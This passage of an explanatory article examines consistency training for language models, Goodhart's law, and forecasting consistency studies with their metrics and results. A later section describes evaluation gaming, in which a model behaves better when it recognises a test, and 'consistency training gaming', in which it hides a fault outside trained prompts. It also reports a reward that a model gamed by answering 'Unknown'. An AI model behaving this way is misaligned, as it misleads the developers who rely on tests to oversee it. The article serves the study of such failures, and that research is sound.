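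The models in that study wrote no reasoning, so Gupta and colleagues looked for the cue's influence inside the network instead of counting mentions. They had previously identified a few attention heads that carry cues to the answer, and they replaced the activations of those heads with their values on the prompt without the cue. After training with BCT, ACT, AttCT or RMCT, this corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors that cues had caused, much as it did in the original models. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training had weakened the cue's effect, but what remained still passed mostly through the same heads. A developer could use this check on a model that no longer mentions cues, but only for cues the developer already knows how to remove from the prompt.

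## Once a model is trained on consistency, what does a consistency test still show?

Passing a consistency test is evidence that a model is sound only if sound models pass more often than unsound ones. A sound model here is one that answers from the evidence and refuses what it should, in new situations as well as familiar ones. Training on the test can teach unsound models to pass without making them sound, and a pass is then only weak evidence of soundness.

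Training models on a consistency test can make a pass much weaker evidence that a model is sound, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all models are sound, and that sound models pass the test 95% of the time and unsound ones 40% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 475 sound ones and 200 unsound ones pass, so a pass raises the developer's confidence that a model is sound from 50% to about 70%. Now suppose that developers train all the models on the test, and the pass rates rise to 99% for sound models and 95% for unsound ones. Then 495 sound models and 475 unsound ones pass, and a pass raises the developer's confidence only from 50% to about 51%.

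In general,

P(sound | pass) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)u)

where π is the share of models that are sound, s is the pass rate of sound models and u is the pass rate of unsound ones. If s and u are equal, the result is just π, and the test has added nothing.

A model that fails the consistency test is probably unsound, even after consistency training. The chance that a failing model is sound is 8% before the training and 17% after it. But only 3% of trained models fail, compared with about a third of untrained ones, so a developer will rarely see a failure.

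Training may also have made some of the unsound models sound, which is its purpose. Suppose it raised the share of sound models from 50% to 80%. A pass then raises the developer's confidence from 80% to 81%. The developer should trust this model more than an untrained model that passed the same test, which had a 70% chance of being sound, although nearly all of that trust comes from the training. So training on a test can be the right decision even if it makes the test much less informative.

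A developer who sees only the pass rate can't tell whether the share of sound models rose. In the first example, the overall pass rate rose from 67.5% to 97% even though no model became sound. It would also have reached 97% if training had made about 97% of all models sound and the unsound ones still passed only 40% of the time.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. People now usually state the law more broadly, saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a school's funding depends on exam results, for example, teachers may drill pupils on past papers, which raises their marks more than their knowledge.

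Goodhart's law holds because a measure and a goal are often correlated only under ordinary conditions. Without consistency training, a model that gives the same answer to ten versions of a question usually does so because it knows the answer. Consistency training rewards any way of producing agreement, including ways that were rare before, such as answering 0 to everything. How much less reliable the measure becomes depends on how strongly developers optimize for it and on whether the shortcut is easier to learn than the correct answers.

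### Looking beyond the trained relation

Training might have produced the right disposition or only surface coherence. The two should differ on relations the model never trained on, so developers can partly test for the disposition by checking whether agreement extends to those relations.

Pres and colleagues hope that consistency training will generalize beyond the cases it trains on, as instruction tuning teaches models to follow many kinds of instruction that weren't in the training examples. The results so far are mixed. BCT made GPT-3.5 less responsive to several cues it hadn't been trained on, but its answers to paraphrased questions varied as much as before. In Gemma 3 4B, the activations on clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart while the answers came closer together.

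### Consistency and accuracy in forecasting

Forecasting is a good place to study this, because researchers can measure consistency immediately and accuracy once the events have happened. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured both for 15 forecasters built from eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. (Newer models have since replaced all of them.)

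The study used ten checks. Some are familiar, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%. The conditional check is more demanding. For example, if there is a 50% chance of rain, and a 40% chance that a match is cancelled if it rains, the chance of both rain and cancellation must be 20%.

To compare different checks on one scale, the researchers imagined a gambler who bets against the forecaster. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, the gambler can bet against both and make money whichever of them wins. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit that the gambler can guarantee. For an event with forecast p and its negation with forecast q, it is

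V = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

This metric is zero when p and q sum to one. For forecasts of 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. For 89% and 1%, which also miss the correct sum by ten points, it is 0.057, because the same error matters more when a forecast is close to certainty. The study also used a second, statistical metric that compares each inconsistency with the expected random noise.

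The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles.

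Before anyone tried to improve it, consistency was a fairly good guide to accuracy. The correlation between a forecaster's total inconsistency and its Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the metric. Error rate on MMLU was a weaker guide, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.55. The conditional check alone reached a correlation of 0.92 on the website questions, but some other checks were almost useless. On the arbitrage metric, the negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where more consistent forecasters tended to be slightly less accurate.

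By the study's formulas, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass seven of the ten checks. It would fail the conditional check, because 50% of 50% is 25%, and a version of that check with three events. These two checks had the highest correlations with accuracy overall. This may be partly because a forecaster can't pass them just by hedging, so passing probably takes more knowledge.

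These correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and the researchers left out any that did worse than random guessing. They also note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The results may help in choosing among existing models, but they don't show that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate.

### Forcing a forecaster to be consistent

Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program that adjusts a model's forecasts without training the model. It collects the model's forecasts for two related questions, then replaces both with the consistent pair that the gambler would use to bet against them. If the model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 70% chance of not winning, the program changes these to about 40% and 60%.

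This doesn't guarantee consistency. To forecast the negated question, the program has to negate it again, and the result may be worded differently from the original. The researchers therefore applied the program to its own output, for up to four rounds. Enforcing all ten checks for four rounds would have cost about $2,500 per question even with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, so they enforced only three: negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. Expected evidence requires the chance of rain to equal the average of its chances with and without some other event, such as a storm warning, weighted by how likely that event is.

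The table shows the percentage of tests that GPT-4o-mini failed on the news questions, before and after four rounds.

| Check | Before | Negation enforced | Paraphrase enforced | Both enforced | Expected evidence enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43 | 9 | 44 | 6 | 53 |
| Paraphrase | 27 | 17 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Expected evidence | 27 | 25 | 28 | 21 | 20 |
| Conditional | 88 | 96 | 95 | 98 | 87 |
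| Two events both happening | 20 | 65 | 12 | 39 | 5 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Enforcing negation cut the failure rate on the negation check from 43% to 9%. But the failure rate on the check for two events happening together more than tripled, and the model's Brier score got worse. The average violation across all ten checks rose by about half. Someone who measured only negation would have seen a large improvement, even though the forecaster had become less accurate and less consistent overall.

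Enforcing the paraphrase or expected evidence check slightly improved the Brier score. With expected evidence, the average violation also fell on all ten checks, although the share of failed negation tests rose. This is the study's most encouraging result, but the gain in accuracy may have little to do with consistency, because both procedures combine several forecasts, which cancels some of their random error. Paleka and colleagues conclude that enforcing one check does not reliably improve the others or the accuracy of the forecasts. They warn that a model could therefore "Goodhart" consistency if developers used it as a training target.

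### Training on consistency and accuracy together

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a model on consistency and measured both its consistency and its accuracy before and after. They use an election to show that making forecasts consistent can make one of them less accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Winning by at least 5% can't be more likely than winning by at least 1%, so at least one forecast is wrong. The smallest change that makes them consistent is to set both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. But if the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the change makes it wrong.

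The researchers started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the web. For each question, another model wrote related questions: its negation, a full set of alternative outcomes where this made sense, and a series of broader or narrower events. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the forecasts in a group, along with GPT-5.1's reasoning, and revise them. In training, they gave about equal weight to accuracy on events with known outcomes, consistency within the group, and staying close to the original forecasts.

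On 1,587 new questions, this reduced the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. The researchers also tested the method with parts removed, along with simpler alternatives. The table shows changes from the original forecasts. Sum violations are cases where the probabilities of a complete set of outcomes don't add up to 100%, and order violations are cases where a narrower event gets a higher probability than a broader one.

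| Method | Brier score | Sum violations | Order violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Training without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Training without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest consistent change | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

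Two methods removed every measured violation, so they would have tied for first on a consistency test. One made the forecasts slightly more accurate and the other less accurate, and both did significantly worse than the full training.

Leaving out the consistency penalty made no significant difference to accuracy. Neither did giving the model ten forecasts for one question instead of forecasts for related questions. So the improvement in accuracy seems to come mainly from training on real outcomes and reading the reasoning. The penalty was still useful because it removed most of the remaining contradictions without measurably reducing accuracy, and contradictory forecasts are hard to act on. But Yuan and colleagues tested the same kinds of relation that they trained on, so their results don't show whether consistency extended to other kinds.

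They also report that GPT-5.1 did worse on negated questions (Brier score 0.176) than on the originals (0.152), although both cover the same events. If GPT-4o-mini was also worse at negated questions, combining the two forecasts would have pulled its better ones towards its worse ones, which may explain why enforcing negation hurt it.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to make forecasts, rewarding accuracy and well-judged confidence but not consistency. The training data was about 50,000 questions made from news articles, plus 2,000 from a forecasting website. After training, the model was more consistent overall on Paleka and colleagues' checks, applied to questions about events up to 2028. The main text gives a 44% improvement on the arbitrage metric, though an appendix gives a smaller one.

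Nobody had trained this model to pass the checks, so the improvement is evidence that its forecasts had become better in some general way. Nobody can yet check this on the 2028 questions, but the model had also become more accurate on questions with known answers. Together, the three studies suggest that training for accuracy can also improve consistency, but that improving consistency alone often does little for accuracy.

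### When a model recognises the test

The forecasters above became more consistent without any awareness of being tested, but a more capable model might pass a test because it recognises it as a test. Evaluation gaming means behaving differently, usually better, when a prompt looks like an evaluation than when it looks like deployment (ordinary use by real users). As in sycophancy, a cue in the prompt changes the model's behaviour, but here the cue is whatever makes the prompt look like a test.

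Much of the recent work on evaluation gaming tries to remove signs of testing from the prompt or stop the model from recognising them. This gets harder as models learn to notice subtler signs. The RMCT researchers have proposed training the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 2% of test-like prompts and 10% of deployment-like ones. Training would push the test-like rate up towards the deployment-like rate of 10%. This deliberately makes the model behave worse in tests so that tests reflect ordinary use more accurately. Developers could then use normal safety training to reduce the rate, which they can now see in tests.

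RMCT suits this purpose better than BCT, which needs a clean prompt, because developers can't be certain that any version of a test is free of signs that it is a test. RMCT is also less likely than BCT to stop the model from mentioning that it suspects a test, and such remarks are among the best evidence developers have of evaluation gaming. This use of RMCT is only a proposal so far, as the group's published experiments are about sycophancy and similar biases.

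The researchers themselves warn that the training could fail in a way that is hard to detect. It makes the model's behaviour match across prompts, but it doesn't control why the behaviour matches or make the model believe that a test is real use. The model might then be consistent only where developers train and test for consistency, which the researchers call "consistency training gaming".

They think it could happen because consistency training doesn't remove the original cause of the fault. If another part of training rewards a model for behaving better in tests, consistency training only pushes the other way. A model could satisfy both by behaving consistently on prompts that resemble consistency training and keeping the fault everywhere else. Developers would then see the same behaviour on test-like and deployment-like prompts and conclude that the problem had gone, even though they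 had written or chosen all of those prompts and none came from real use.

For now, the researchers advise against adding consistency training to the normal process for making models safe. They recommend training a separate copy for consistency and keeping it alongside the model people use. Developers can then give both the same evaluation. If the original takes a forbidden shortcut in 2% of cases and the copy does so in 9%, the original may have been behaving well because it recognised it was being tested.

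In this arrangement, the deployed model never trains on the consistency test, so its own results on that test remain informative. A difference between the copy and the deployed model can't prove evaluation gaming, because fine-tuning may have changed the copy in other ways. The researchers therefore want developers to use the comparison only to flag models for further investigation. Similar results wouldn't rule out gaming either, since the training might have failed to change how the copy behaves when it recognises a test.

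Pres and colleagues are more optimistic about consistency training, but they say developers still need separate tests for deception and for situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it.

### Keeping some relations out of training

The most obvious safeguard is a held-out relation, which developers use for testing but never for training. If unsound models still pass it only 40% of the time, a pass is as informative as it was before training. In Paleka and colleagues' experiment, held-out checks showed signs of a problem that the negation check alone would have missed.

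A relation can be nominally held out of training and still closely resemble what the model was trained on. Paleka and colleagues describe it as cheating to enforce a check and then test it with related questions generated in the same way. Similarly, if a model has been trained to ignore "I think the answer is C", testing it with "My guess would be C" adds little.

A held-out relation also loses its value if developers keep using it to choose between models. Suppose a developer trains ten models, all of them unsound, and releases the first one that passes. If each has an independent 40% chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is

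1 − 0.6¹⁰ = 99.4%

Although no model has trained on the relation, we can now learn almost nothing from a pass. The same thing happens more slowly when a developer adjusts the training after every failure until the failures stop.

### Using relations of a different kind

Testing several held-out relations is better than testing one only if they can catch different faults. With the pass rates from the first example, one pass would raise a developer's confidence from 50% to 70%, and a second, independent pass would raise it to 85%. If every model that passes one test also passes the other, the confidence stays at 70% after the second pass. For a model trained to ignore users' suggestions, it would make sense to test paraphrases, the order of the options and contradictions between answers, as well as more suggestions.

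Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster would struggle to pass many different checks without a consistent model of the world. Varied checks do rule out some shortcuts. For example, a forecaster that gives the same answer to every question can't pass all ten of their checks, because the negation check requires that answer to be 50% and the conditional check requires it to be 0% or 100%.

A consistent model of the world can still be wrong. A forecaster could treat every basic event as an independent toss of a fair coin and calculate everything else from that. It would give 50% to rain, 50% to a strike and 25% to both. This forecaster would pass all ten checks without knowing anything about the weather or the unions. Testing different kinds of relation can reveal that a model has learned a trick that works for only some of them, but it can't reveal errors that are consistent with each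 other.

### Searching for new failures

A model trained on a fixed list of tests can learn to pass those particular tests. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random during training, or using an adversary that looks for questions the model is likely to answer inconsistently. Searching for failures made a large difference in prompt injection, where defences that looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks often failed against an attacker that could adapt.

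A contradiction found by a search is convincing evidence of inconsistency whatever the model was trained on, provided the questions really are related in the way the test assumes. This is less certain when a language model wrote the questions. Yuan and colleagues had another model screen their related questions, then read 150 of the approved groups themselves and found no mistakes. An adversary that searches for failures may produce more invalid questions, because they are an easy way to make a consistent model look inconsistent.

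A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the adversary might not have been good enough. Pres and colleagues suggest training a model to write prompts that make it break its own rules. This would be easy to run on a large scale, but the prompts may miss the situations in which the model fails, and a model that hides a fault may also search poorly for it. An adversary based on a different model would be more independent. If developers then train on the failures it finds, they need a new search to check whether the training removed the problem or only moved it.

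### Checking against correct answers

Where correct answers are known, they are the best safeguard, because a model can't get them right just by agreeing with itself. They also let developers measure how much a consistency test still shows after training, by counting how often the model's wrong answers pass it. If 40% of wrong answers passed before training and 95% pass now, a pass on other questions should carry very little weight.

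People need consistency tests most where there are no correct answers to check against. A test that still works on school mathematics may not work on unsolved research problems. Forecasts can eventually be checked, but Yuan and colleagues could score only those about events that had been settled by the time of their study, and nobody can yet score a forecast about 2028. Questions about past events are a poor substitute because the outcomes may be in the model's training data.

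Scores based on correct answers can become targets too. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, one version of the training rewarded a model's answer and its stated confidence q with

R = 2q − q² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

A model that makes a guess with a 10% chance of being right, and reports 10% confidence, gets an average reward of 0.01. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence gets 0, which is almost as good, and the trained model did this in about 40% of its responses. When the researchers added an extra point for a correct answer, the average reward for the same guess rose to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of responses. The original reward was a sound measure of forecasting skill, but training on it taught the model to stop guessing on hard questions.

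### Recording what a model trained on

These safeguards work only if developers know which tests a model has already trained on. A useful record would list the relations, the prompts and the programs that generated them. It would also include the number of model versions developers trained and the results they used to choose between them, because picking the best of ten versions by their scores on a test can spoil that test even if none of them trained on it.

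Even a careful developer may not have all this information. Paleka and colleagues published their datasets, so the internet text used to train later models could include the questions. Developers also train models on text written by other models, and may know little about how those other models were trained.

Even a complete record of the training data would leave some uncertainty about the tests that aren't on it. Training on one relation can help a model pass a test of another, and the record doesn't show whether that happened because the model became sound or because the same shortcut works on both. The record can still show which passes deserve little weight. People outside the company can use it this way only if they can check it, either against the training data or with an auditor who has seen the data.
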